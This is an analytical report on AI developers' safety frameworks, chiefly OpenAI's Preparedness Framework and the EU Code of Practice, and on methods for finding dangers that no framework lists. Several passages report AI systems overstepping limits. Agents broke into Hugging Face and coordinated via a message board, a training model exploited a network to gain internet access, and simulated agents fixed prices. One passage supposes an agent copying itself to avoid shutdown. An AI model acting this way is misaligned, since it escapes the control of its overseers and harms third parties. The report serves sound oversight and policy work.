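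One of the October complaints concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide. His parents allege that over three months, ChatGPT steered him from an interest in Stoic philosophy towards nihilism, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In an earlier case, the mother of 40-year-old Austin Gordon alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that fosters unhealthy dependence. OpenAI called his death a "very tragic situation" and said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

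These are allegations, and the early rulings mostly concern procedure. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself to continue. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the dispute was about whether two related suits could run at once. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

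Chat records in such cases can show how a conversation might harm someone, which a survey can't. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because some of the claims may be wrong, and other families may never see the conversations or may decide not to sue.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe an accumulating harm to society as a whole, in which no AI system rebels and nobody plots a coup. Their argument has six steps:

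1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, institutions need people less, which weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI helps them do it more effectively.
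5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when wealthy companies lobby for weaker laws.
6. If all these systems drift the same way, people eventually can't influence what happens to them or even secure basic necessities.

The second step has some historical support. States that needed taxes, soldiers and educated workers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that raises $70 billion of its $100 billion budget by taxing wages will eventually lose revenue if it neglects its schools. If AI companies supply $90 billion of that budget instead, the government can neglect the schools and lose little revenue.

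Competition is supposed to drive the third step. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, so a manager who sees the danger can't avert it alone. Labour's share of American economic output, which Kulveit and colleagues say has stayed around 60% for more than a century, does not yet show the effect. However, they also present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so a period of high wages would not refute their argument.

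Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

### Objections to the argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. That assumption may not hold. If millions of people lost their incomes, companies would lose customers and governments might face unrest, and either could slow AI development long before people became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI-run businesses might increasingly trade with one another, but that would happen at a late stage, and the disruption could come earlier.

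Another objection is that institutions restrain one another, so a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They may underestimate the power of the vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well, partly because they vote in large numbers. But those democracies still need their younger citizens to work, and no one has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when it needs almost none of them to work.

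The argument that people would lose bargaining power if AI replaced most of their work is a good one. The further claim that this would lead to a permanent loss of control in every country is much more speculative, because it requires voters, courts and governments to fail to reverse the trend over many years.

### Accumulating harms against the five tests

Emotional reliance is a plausible route to severe harm, though researchers have not established how often chatbots cause it. It is net new at least in scale, because in 2021 nobody could offer a billion people personal conversation at any hour. Whether it counts as severe depends on whether OpenAI would add up unconnected victims. Adding them up is easier to justify here than for fraud, because a single model repeats the same behaviour, whereas fraud is the work of many separate criminals. The baseline tests are a first step towards measuring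 the harm, but they don't closely track deaths or injuries.

The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the hardest test to apply. A death is immediate and permanent for the person and the family, but the number of deaths grows gradually, and a developer can remedy the problem by changing the model for every user at once. OpenAI updated its model in October 2025, for example, and estimated that responses then fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often.

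However, a remedy helps only people who have not yet been harmed. At 6,000 victims a year, 500 people are harmed each month, so the total reaches 1,000 if the developer takes two months to notice and fix the problem, and 4,000 if it takes eight. The developer might not notice at all, because a rise from 100 to 105 cases in a million is so hard to see. OpenAI can reasonably treat this harm as remediable only if it has a way to detect it quickly.

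Gradual disempowerment could become irremediable, because people might lose the money and political influence they need to resist it before the harm is obvious. Mowshowitz's worry that OpenAI's criteria lead it to act too late applies here. A capability threshold would still be the wrong response, because no test of a model measures how much a government needs its citizens, and one developer that held back a model would change little if its competitors released theirs.

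### Monitoring, reporting, product rules and liability

Monitoring after release suits emotional reliance better than a threshold does, because only real use reveals rare effects. Phang and colleagues showed that a company can classify conversations automatically without employees reading them. But a developer sees only the conversation, so it usually doesn't learn whether a user later went to hospital. It may also prefer not to publish an unflattering result. OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with its past ones, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the problem was growing.

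Incident reporting could help detect harms that are spread across many users. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects from many doctors because one doctor rarely sees enough cases to notice a pattern. If 6,000 people harmed by a chatbot in one year each went to one of 20,000 hospitals at random, about three-quarters of the hospitals would see none of them. A shared database might reveal the pattern if doctors asked patients about chatbots and investigators could compare the reports with the company's records.

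Regulators can impose product rules before anyone has proved what caused a particular death. They could ban chatbots from making users feel guilty for ending a conversation, or require the break reminders and crisis hotlines that OpenAI has introduced voluntarily. The Habib family wants to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe. That would protect some children but also take ChatGPT away from those who use it harmlessly for homework. Rules about particular features would interfere less with harmless use, but they cover only features regulators already know to be harmful.

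Liability gives companies a financial reason to look for harm themselves. In March 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman harmed as a child by addictive features of Instagram and YouTube. Instagram's owner, Meta, made about $165 million in profit a day in 2025, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, so the award equals less than an hour of Meta's profit. Thousands of similar claims could cost far more. In June, the judge upheld the verdict because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

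It is uncertain whether the same approach will work against chatbots. Product liability applies to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court in an earlier case against Character.AI treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question was still open when the parties settled. Mondaq also describes a New York case in which a federal court dismissed claims about addictive online gambling because state law required a physical injury. Product liability may therefore cover a death with a detailed chat record but not a slight increase in loneliness among a million users.

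None of these tools does much about gradual disempowerment, which may occur even when every product works as intended and no customer complains. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy's output goes to workers and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much of popular culture people still create. Statistical agencies would be better placed than developers to collect most of these figures, because each developer sees only how its own models are used.

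## How dangers are added to and removed from the lists

A developer can add a danger to its safety framework after reviewing the framework, or split a domain and keep a threshold for only part of it. A law can require a developer to assess a danger it had left out, and a developer can also decide after an incident that its framework is out of date.

### Reviews by the developer

In April 2026, Google revised its framework to add lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for CBRN weapons and for stealth and situational awareness. Both domains were already on its list, so the change lowered the level of ability that Google tracks without adding a domain.

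Google and OpenAI have signed the EU Code of Practice, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires signatories to review their frameworks at least every 12 months once they have a model on the market. In each review, a company must check whether it has followed its framework since the last review and whether the framework suits the models it expects to develop and sell over the next 12 months. A developer planning to let thousands of agents work together next year would therefore have to consider now whether its framework covers them.

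The company must hold the review sooner if it has good reason to think its framework has become inadequate. One such reason is a serious incident or near miss, even if it involved another company's similar model.

After any update, the company must record how and why it changed the framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The company does not have to get the office's approval.

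### Splitting and demotion

OpenAI changed its list much more in April 2025. The table compares its 2023 categories with what OpenAI announced for version 2.

| Category in 2023 | Kept a threshold in 2025 | Moved to research in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Nothing |
| CBRN weapons | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation |
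| Persuasion | Nothing | Nothing |

Model autonomy seems to have become at least three categories, only one of which has a threshold.

Splitting a domain can make a framework more precise. A model that is good at explaining how to grow a virus may be useless to someone building a nuclear weapon, and a single CBRN rating can't show the difference.

But splitting can also reduce protection without the developer having to say it has dropped a danger. Suppose an agent can rent servers, copy itself onto them and avoid shutdown, but is no help with AI research or hacking. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could presumably have rated it dangerous for its autonomy and held it back. Under version 2, the agent would reach no threshold, because autonomous replication is only a Research Category.

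The 2025 announcement explained these demotions by saying that the Research Categories do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. In May 2026, OpenAI gave a more specific reason for demoting nuclear weapons, which was that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. This explains why OpenAI can't measure the danger well, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

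OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree to these changes. It says the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the Preparedness Framework, is made up of the company's own leaders.

### The EU Code's fixed list and open search

Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that signatories who follow the Code comply with the AI Act. Other companies have to prove compliance another way, which means more paperwork and less certainty. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

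For every model the Code covers, a signatory must assess the four specified systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others, in three steps:

1. List the risks that the model could pose, using five broad types. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, summarises these as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. The company has to take account of incidents, near misses, and what it learns from monitoring models in use.
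2. Analyse the nature of each risk and where it comes from.
3. Decide which of the risks are systemic.

Under the Code, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. A risk is more likely to be classed as systemic if the harm would come quickly, reach many people or be hard to reverse, but none of these is required. A slow harm can therefore qualify even if it would fail OpenAI's last test. The Code also doesn't require the risk to be measurable, and it tells companies to take particular care when the data are too poor for a complete assessment.

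Most of the dangers that developers' own lists omit appear somewhere in the Code.

| Danger | How the Code refers to it | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | A specified systemic risk | Always assess it |
| Help in seizing power | "Concentration of power", an example of a risk | Consider it in the open search |
| Emotional reliance | "Public mental health", an example of a risk | Consider it in the open search |
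| Fraud and market manipulation | "Economic security", an example that could cover both | Consider it in the open search |
| Long-horizon planning | A capability that can be a source of risk | Consider it when analysing other risks |
| Collusion between agents | A tendency that can be a source of risk | Consider it when analysing other risks |

However, the company runs the search, so it can consider a danger and then reject it. Suppose a companion chatbot has 200 million users, and doctors report that some of them have stopped seeing their friends. The company has to consider public mental health, and the number of users is one reason to call the risk systemic. But the company could argue that people also become attached to older and cheaper chatbots, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. If it accepts this argument, the Code does not require it to test for the danger or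 write a scenario of how the harm might occur.

There is little public sign that the open search has added anything to OpenAI's list. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names the same four systemic risks that the Code specifies. OpenAI may have identified others in its reports to the AI Office on particular models.

### How OpenAI meets the duty on manipulation

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but it still has to assess manipulation because it signed the Code. It does this under the Frontier Governance Framework, though more loosely than it assesses the other three risks.

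In the Code, Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". They are particularly concerned about long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. OpenAI's definition also begins with the strategic distortion of behaviour, but its examples are all coordinated campaigns, such as election interference. A chatbot that spent months persuading one central banker to ignore a failing bank would clearly fit the Code's definition and might also fit OpenAI's.

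For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory to the Code must gather outside information, test the model, work out how the harm could happen, estimate the risk, and monitor the model after release. It must do a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model for each risk, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the signatory has looked for evaluators and found none.

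OpenAI is still developing an approach to manipulation, and leans towards monitoring after release instead of testing before it. Taken literally, this falls short of the Code, which asks for both.

OpenAI has two possible defences. The Code allows the depth of an assessment to vary with the size of the risk, so a company that considers manipulation a modest risk can run fewer tests for it. The published document is also just a summary. Only the AI Office, which gets the full version, can check whether OpenAI does more than it says in public.

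### The signatory taskforce

In February 2026, the AI Office set up a taskforce of the Code's 29 signatories to help them apply the Code consistently before full enforcement began in August. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office used the July 17 meeting to explain how companies can study how people use a model after release and include the results in their risk assessments.

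The advice applies to manipulation, although CADE's summary doesn't mention it. The AI Office described information from real use as a complement to testing before release, whereas OpenAI suggests monitoring for manipulation instead of such testing. If the AI Office keeps its view when it enforces the Code, OpenAI may have to develop tests for manipulation that its own framework no longer requires.

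### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face incident

On August 18, 2026, five weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI cited the break-in, Astra's hacking ability, and a wider tightening of standards as its models improve.

The incident exposed a weakness in when the safeguards applied more than a gap in the list of dangers, since hacking was already a Tracked Category. Constantin reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity.

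Around the same time, a dispute began over who at OpenAI was responsible for the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had closed its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

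The division of work matters for unlisted dangers whether or not the team still exists. The three subjects the spokesperson named are OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. Each leader has good reason to notice new dangers within one category, but it is less clear who is responsible for noticing a danger outside all three. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do it. The Frontier Governance Framework also lets several executives, including a Head of Preparedness, propose changes to it.

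OpenAI had apparently not published a new Preparedness Framework by late November. On September 1, it still used the existing one to designate Astra as Critical. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines later that month on alignment, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. Those guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, so they could not replace the Preparedness Framework on their own.

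On November 18, OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from training to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, describes a second incident on September 20, in which a model in training exploited a badly configured network to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

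These measures may protect against dangers that OpenAI has never listed, since a model that staff can stop in 35 seconds has less time to do harm of any kind. But the three domains with thresholds appear unchanged since April 2025. A new framework could add others, and OpenAI has said little publicly about which ones it is considering.

Incidents are also a poor way to discover dangers that produce no obvious event. The break-in had a victim that could report it, and investigators could read the agents' messages. But if a chatbot slightly increases the number of people who harm themselves, or pricing agents slowly learn to collude, the company may never realise that something has gone wrong.

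### How the routes compare

The routes differ in how far the developer has to explain itself and whether anyone else has a say.

| Change | Published reason | Outside consent | Testing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google adds Tracked Capability Levels, 2026 | To cover harm that is significant but not severe | Not needed | Google tests for the new levels |
| OpenAI demotes nuclear and radiological weapons, 2025 | Does not yet meet the criteria; a specific reason followed in 2026 | Not needed | OpenAI continues research, without a threshold |
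| OpenAI removes persuasion, 2025 | Does not meet the criteria, but OpenAI did not say which | Not needed | OpenAI promised further study, but no release depends on it |
| The EU Code specifies manipulation, 2025 | The type, nature and sources of the risk, and international practice | A signatory cannot remove it alone | Signatories must assess each new model the Code covers |
| OpenAI begins its rewrite, 2026 | The break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | Not needed | No Tracked Category is known to have changed |

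The legal route is the only one where a developer can't reverse the decision by itself. It has already brought back at least two of the dangers that lost their thresholds at OpenAI in 2025. Manipulation and nuclear weapons both appear in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published 13 months later, but neither regained a threshold. The document has no tiers for manipulation, and its upper tiers for CBRN describe only biological and chemical weapons.

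California's SB 53 has also affected OpenAI's list, since the company's definition of loss of control repeats the crimes that the statute names.

This protection is limited, partly because a company can leave the Code, although it would still have to assess systemic risks under the AI Act. The Code's rules on recording changes apply to the framework that a company writes for the Code. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, which it keeps separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to publish any important change to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, with its reasons. That promise would not clearly apply if OpenAI dropped a category from the Preparedness Framework alone, yet the Preparedness Framework contains its strictest rules on when it must hold back a model or stop developing it.

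### Why developers remove dangers

People have offered four explanations for why a developer might remove a danger from its list: new evidence that the danger is small, a lack of good tests, the cost of safeguards, and pressure from competitors. Public records support the lack of good tests as an explanation fairly well for nuclear weapons and less well for persuasion, but they don't establish any of the other three.

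When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it cited its criteria rather than new evidence, so new evidence probably didn't prompt the decision. The largest persuasion experiment, with almost 77,000 people, was still under way at the time. OpenAI's stated reason for leaving out nuclear weapons is that it can't get the evidence.

A lack of tests explains the nuclear decision well, because OpenAI says what prevents it from studying the danger and has kept the subject under research. It also plausibly explains the persuasion decision, since OpenAI was still working out how to assess manipulation a year later. But a lack of tests is a reason to do more research, so it doesn't explain why persuasion went straight from having a threshold to being on neither list.

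The role of cost is harder to assess. OpenAI's spending on monitoring shows that safeguards are expensive, but that monitoring is for a danger it kept on its list. Constantin reported that OpenAI had described the changes to its preparedness team as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Even if that report is accurate, the changes came 15 months after OpenAI removed persuasion, so they are weak evidence of its motives for that decision.

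OpenAI states in its framework that it may relax safeguards because of competition, but it does not give competition as a reason for shortening the list. Such "marginal-risk" clauses apply when a rival releases a potentially unsafe model. The EU taskforce discussed them in July 2026, and CADE reports that the AI Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

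Persuasion could fit this explanation, because in April 2025 OpenAI had a limit on persuasive models that its main competitors had not adopted. But a motive doesn't prove that OpenAI acted on it, and Google accepted a similar limit five months later despite much the same competition.

OpenAI could partly settle this question by stating in its new framework, for each danger it has removed or demoted, which of the five tests the danger failed, what evidence the company relied on, and what result would put the danger back on the list. Outsiders still couldn't be sure of the company's motives, but they could check whether its stated reasons were true and still applied.

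## Ways to look for dangers that no list names

Someone has to notice a danger before anyone can add it to a safety framework. People searching for new dangers can start from other people's lists, a diagram of how a system works, hands-on testing, past accidents or expert forecasts. A developer can also decide in advance to give a wider review to any model above a certain level of general ability, even if nobody has identified a specific danger.

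### OpenAI's "unknown unknowns" process

In 2023, OpenAI made the search for new dangers one of the five main elements of its Preparedness Framework. It conceded that the framework's four categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continuous process for finding others. Its Preparedness team was to follow new research and watch for misuse. If the team thought a danger deserved its own category, it would draft the new text, set out the evidence for and against, and put the case in its monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders would then receive it.

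The phrase "unknown unknowns" does not appear in version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI's list of 12 key changes at the end of that document does not include the removal of this process.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | The Preparedness team | No particular team |
| Where ideas come from | Mainly research and observed misuse | Internal research and, where appropriate, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government |
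| Who can propose a new category | The Preparedness team or any other team | Not specified |
| How often | A monthly report | A periodic review of the categories, and a review of the framework at least once a year |
| Urgent cases | Fast track | Fast track |

OpenAI still looks for new dangers. Version 2 allows for more outside advice and mentions sandbagging, which the 2023 text did not. But it no longer assigns the search to anyone or sets a monthly deadline. A person who had to report every month would have needed to explain what they had looked for, even if they had found nothing.

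Most of what OpenAI wrote about "unknown unknowns" described the job of looking for dangers that it had not yet identified. A company can assign that job without knowing what the person will find, even though testers have nothing to test in an empty category. OpenAI did not say in version 2 whether the process had ever led to a proposal.

### Catalogues of risks

The easiest way to look for unlisted dangers is to read what other people worry about. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks that researchers extracted from 74 published frameworks and classifications. They sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and classified each by its cause, including whether a person or an AI would bring it about and whether it would be intentional.

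A developer could write down which threshold or policy covers each of the 24 subdomains. Any subdomain without one would be a candidate for closer study. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a similar project for laws and policies, which matched more than 1,000 governance documents to the risks they cover.

When the database was first released in 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. A developer that relies on its own list is therefore likely to miss a risk that someone else has already recorded. However, the 30% figure counts every risk equally, so it doesn't show how many of the severe risks a typical list misses.

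The database has more than doubled since August 2024, when it held about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Most of the new entries fitted under existing headings, but the danger from many AI agents interacting got its own subdomain in the edition with 65 frameworks, as Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* notes. That edition dates from April 2025, 15 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together. Anyone who checked a test plan against the catalogue would have had a reason to ask what the agents might do as a group, but they could not have predicted from the heading alone that the agents would set up a message board and divide the work.

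The number of entries on a subject reflects how much people have written about it. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the frameworks mentioned privacy and security, while only about 40% mentioned misinformation. These percentages are weak evidence of which problems do more harm. A catalogue can show that a list omits a danger, but only if someone has already written about that danger.

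### Hazard analysis

Engineers can study how a particular system works to find hazards that nobody has written about. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed one method for doing this, called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Engineers who use it treat accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent buy its supplies. The engineers first choose the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient dying for lack of treatment, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as having less than three days' worth of saline. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. In the diagram, a manager gives the agent a budget and rules, the agent sends orders to a wholesaler, and a scanner in the storeroom sends the agent a count of the remaining stock.

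For every instruction in the diagram, the engineers ask how it could be unsafe. For the agent's orders, they would ask four questions:

- What if the agent doesn't order? The saline runs out.
- What if it orders when it shouldn't? It might buy fake saline from an unapproved seller.
- What if it orders at the wrong time? The delivery might arrive after the last bag has gone.
- What if it stops too soon or continues too long? It might cancel a standing order after one quiet week.

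Finally, they look for causes. The agent might not order more bags because the scanner counts expired ones as stock. Or the manager might have told it to cut storage costs, and it did so by letting supplies run low. Neither failure requires an especially capable model, so no capability threshold would reveal either one.

The analysis can also reveal dangers involving many agents if the engineers draw a large enough diagram. Suppose 400 hospitals use the same agent and each needs 1,000 bags of saline a month. The wholesaler has 600,000 bags, enough for six weeks. After a fire at a saline factory, every agent orders three months' supply. Each agent has done what its hospital wanted, but the first 200 orders empty the warehouse and the other 200 hospitals get nothing.

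The main weakness of the method is that it depends on what engineers include in the diagram. Engineers who drew only one hospital would have missed this danger. The method is also slow. If a diagram contains 12 kinds of instruction, the four questions produce 48 cases, and each case may have several causes. The result is a list of ways things could go wrong, with no estimate of how likely they are.

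A developer can't do this for every business that uses its model, so the company that builds or buys a particular agent is better placed to do it. But developers could use STPA on their own research systems. If OpenAI had analysed its July 2026 hacking test this way, the engineers would probably have asked what an agent might do if its task were impossible, and what would happen if it could contact the other agents. This is easier to see in hindsight, but both questions are routine in this kind of analysis, and engineers can ask them without knowing how capable the agents are.

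### Open-ended testing

Evaluators testing a threat domain ordinarily decide in advance what to look for, such as help with making a virus. In open-ended testing, a developer gives people from different fields access to an unreleased model and asks them to report anything that worries them. Other testers try to reproduce each finding. The developer then writes a threat model for each finding that was reproduced and decides whether it needs a regular test.

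Simulations with few restrictions can also reveal unlisted dangers. Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench to test coherence, but it also revealed price-fixing, which neither OpenAI nor Google lists as a threat domain. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well agents could hack, and investigators learned from it that hundreds of agents could organise themselves.

In both cases, people found something important that they had not set out to measure. But Andon Labs and OpenAI did not compare open-ended testing with domain tests on the same model, so these cases don't show how often open-ended testing works. A fair comparison would give two teams the same model and number of hours, with one team running the standard tests and the other exploring. A year later, researchers could check which team had found more of the serious problems that emerged in use.

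Testers can easily miss rare behaviour that they aren't specifically looking for. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 500, 20 testers who each run ten sessions have a 33% chance of seeing it. They would need about 1,500 sessions in total for a 95% chance. AI systems could run that many cheaply, but people would still have to decide which findings mattered.

Even a large team of testers can't see harm that takes months to develop or affects a few people in a million. The hospital agents might also behave perfectly in a test, because the shortage arises only when hundreds of them respond to the same event.

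### Incident databases and forecasting panels

Incident databases can reveal harms that appear only in real use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that classifies reported incidents by cause, the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the developer allegedly involved. Researchers can group similar incidents and compare the groups with a developer's list. A group that matches no domain on the list may point to a missing danger.

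Some researchers have built classifications from actual incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes one based on 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and another by MITRE, an American research organisation, based on 135 incidents with chatbots. This method makes the classifications less likely to reflect fashionable worries. But newspapers and the people who report incidents have their own interests, so the selection is still uneven.

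The method also finds dangers late. If people report 2% of the cases in which a product causes a certain harm, and investigators notice a pattern after five reports, about 250 people will already have been harmed. For a pandemic or a coup, waiting for even one incident would be unacceptable. Reports of near misses help because they can reveal a danger before it does serious harm.

A forecasting panel tries to anticipate dangers that have not yet caused an incident. The organisers choose people from several fields and ask each of them privately how AI could cause severe harm. They combine the answers, and everyone estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The panellists then read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. The private first round matters because a panel that only ranks someone else's list can't add dangers to it.

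The MIT AI Risk Initiative has surveyed experts on which AI risks will cause the most severe harm, with and without practical countermeasures. The results can help a developer decide which gaps to study first, but it is hard to tell whether the experts are right about rare disasters. If they correctly give a disaster a 2% chance of happening each year, there is still about a 90% chance that it won't happen in the next five years, so five years without the disaster would be only weak evidence that they had overestimated the risk.

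### General triggers

A general trigger determines when a developer should search, which the methods above don't do. It requires a wider review once a model reaches a certain level on a broad measure.

The simplest measure is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Developers know this number roughly before training begins, so they have time to prepare. But better algorithms make the number less meaningful. Davidson and colleagues report that the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations now would take only about 7 × 10^25 a year later, which is below California's threshold.

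OpenAI's 2023 framework dealt with this by using effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. OpenAI promised to retest its models whenever effective compute more than doubled. If a new model used 1.5 times as much computing power and its algorithms were 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute would be 2.25 times as high, which would trigger new tests. But the tests covered only the four listed categories, so the trigger did not require anyone to look for other dangers.

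A broad capability index, which combines the results of many tests, measures what a model can do instead of what went into it. Its weakness is that models eventually get nearly everything right on those tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely stopped being useful by the time of GPT-4. A time-horizon measure can be extended by adding longer tasks, but its estimates for leading models are very uncertain.

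Pachocki instead proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. The middle column below converts this to the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
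|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

These results are the best argument for a general trigger. OpenAI could measure the steady improvement in prediction, but it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will come next either, and admits that "we may not be testing for them today". A list of dangers can't include an ability that surprises even the model's developer, but a trigger set slightly above 0.70 could start a review before the ability appeared.

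Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a trigger, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. It doesn't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training, including step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous while its score stayed the same. Developers also use different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to check the results or test another company's model. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. As models get closer to it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so the triggers would have to be closer together.

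Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR staff member who doubts that it is exactly the right measure but prefers it to compute alone, because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A combination of measures would be harder to evade. A developer could require a review when a model passed a set level on any one of three measures, though this would produce more false alarms.

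The main objection to all these triggers is that reviewers still wouldn't know what to test or which safeguard to apply. If a trigger had gone off just before OpenAI's models became good at mathematics, reviewers could have spent weeks testing biology and persuasion and learned nothing about the change.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes industry-wide thresholds and partly answers this objection by making monitoring the main condition for passing the first one. Monitoring can catch an agent that attacks a company in a way nobody predicted. It would help less in the hospital case, because each agent's order would look sensible to anyone who saw it. OpenAI also gives no number for the first threshold and accepts that applying such standards will require some judgement.

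A trigger would be more useful if it started a search for dangers missing from the developer's list. Once a model passed the chosen level, the developer could be required to check the list against a catalogue, run open-ended tests, and analyse the hazards of the model's most important new uses.

### Cost, false alarms and who should search

Checking a list against 24 headings might take one person a few days. Open-ended testing and hazard analysis take far longer, and investigating false alarms can take more work than the search itself. Suppose a developer receives 200 reports of possible new dangers in a year, of which four are serious. A quick review flags three of the four, but it also flags 10% of the other 196. The developer then has about 23 reports to study in depth, about 20 of them false alarms. If each report takes two person-months, the work would keep four people busy for most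 of a year.

A company that can halt its most advanced training for days at a time can manage that. False alarms at this stage only waste researchers' time, so the developer can reasonably investigate reports that would be too weak to justify a threshold. The quick review missed the fourth serious danger, which is a reason to keep rejected reports and reread them when similar ones arrive.

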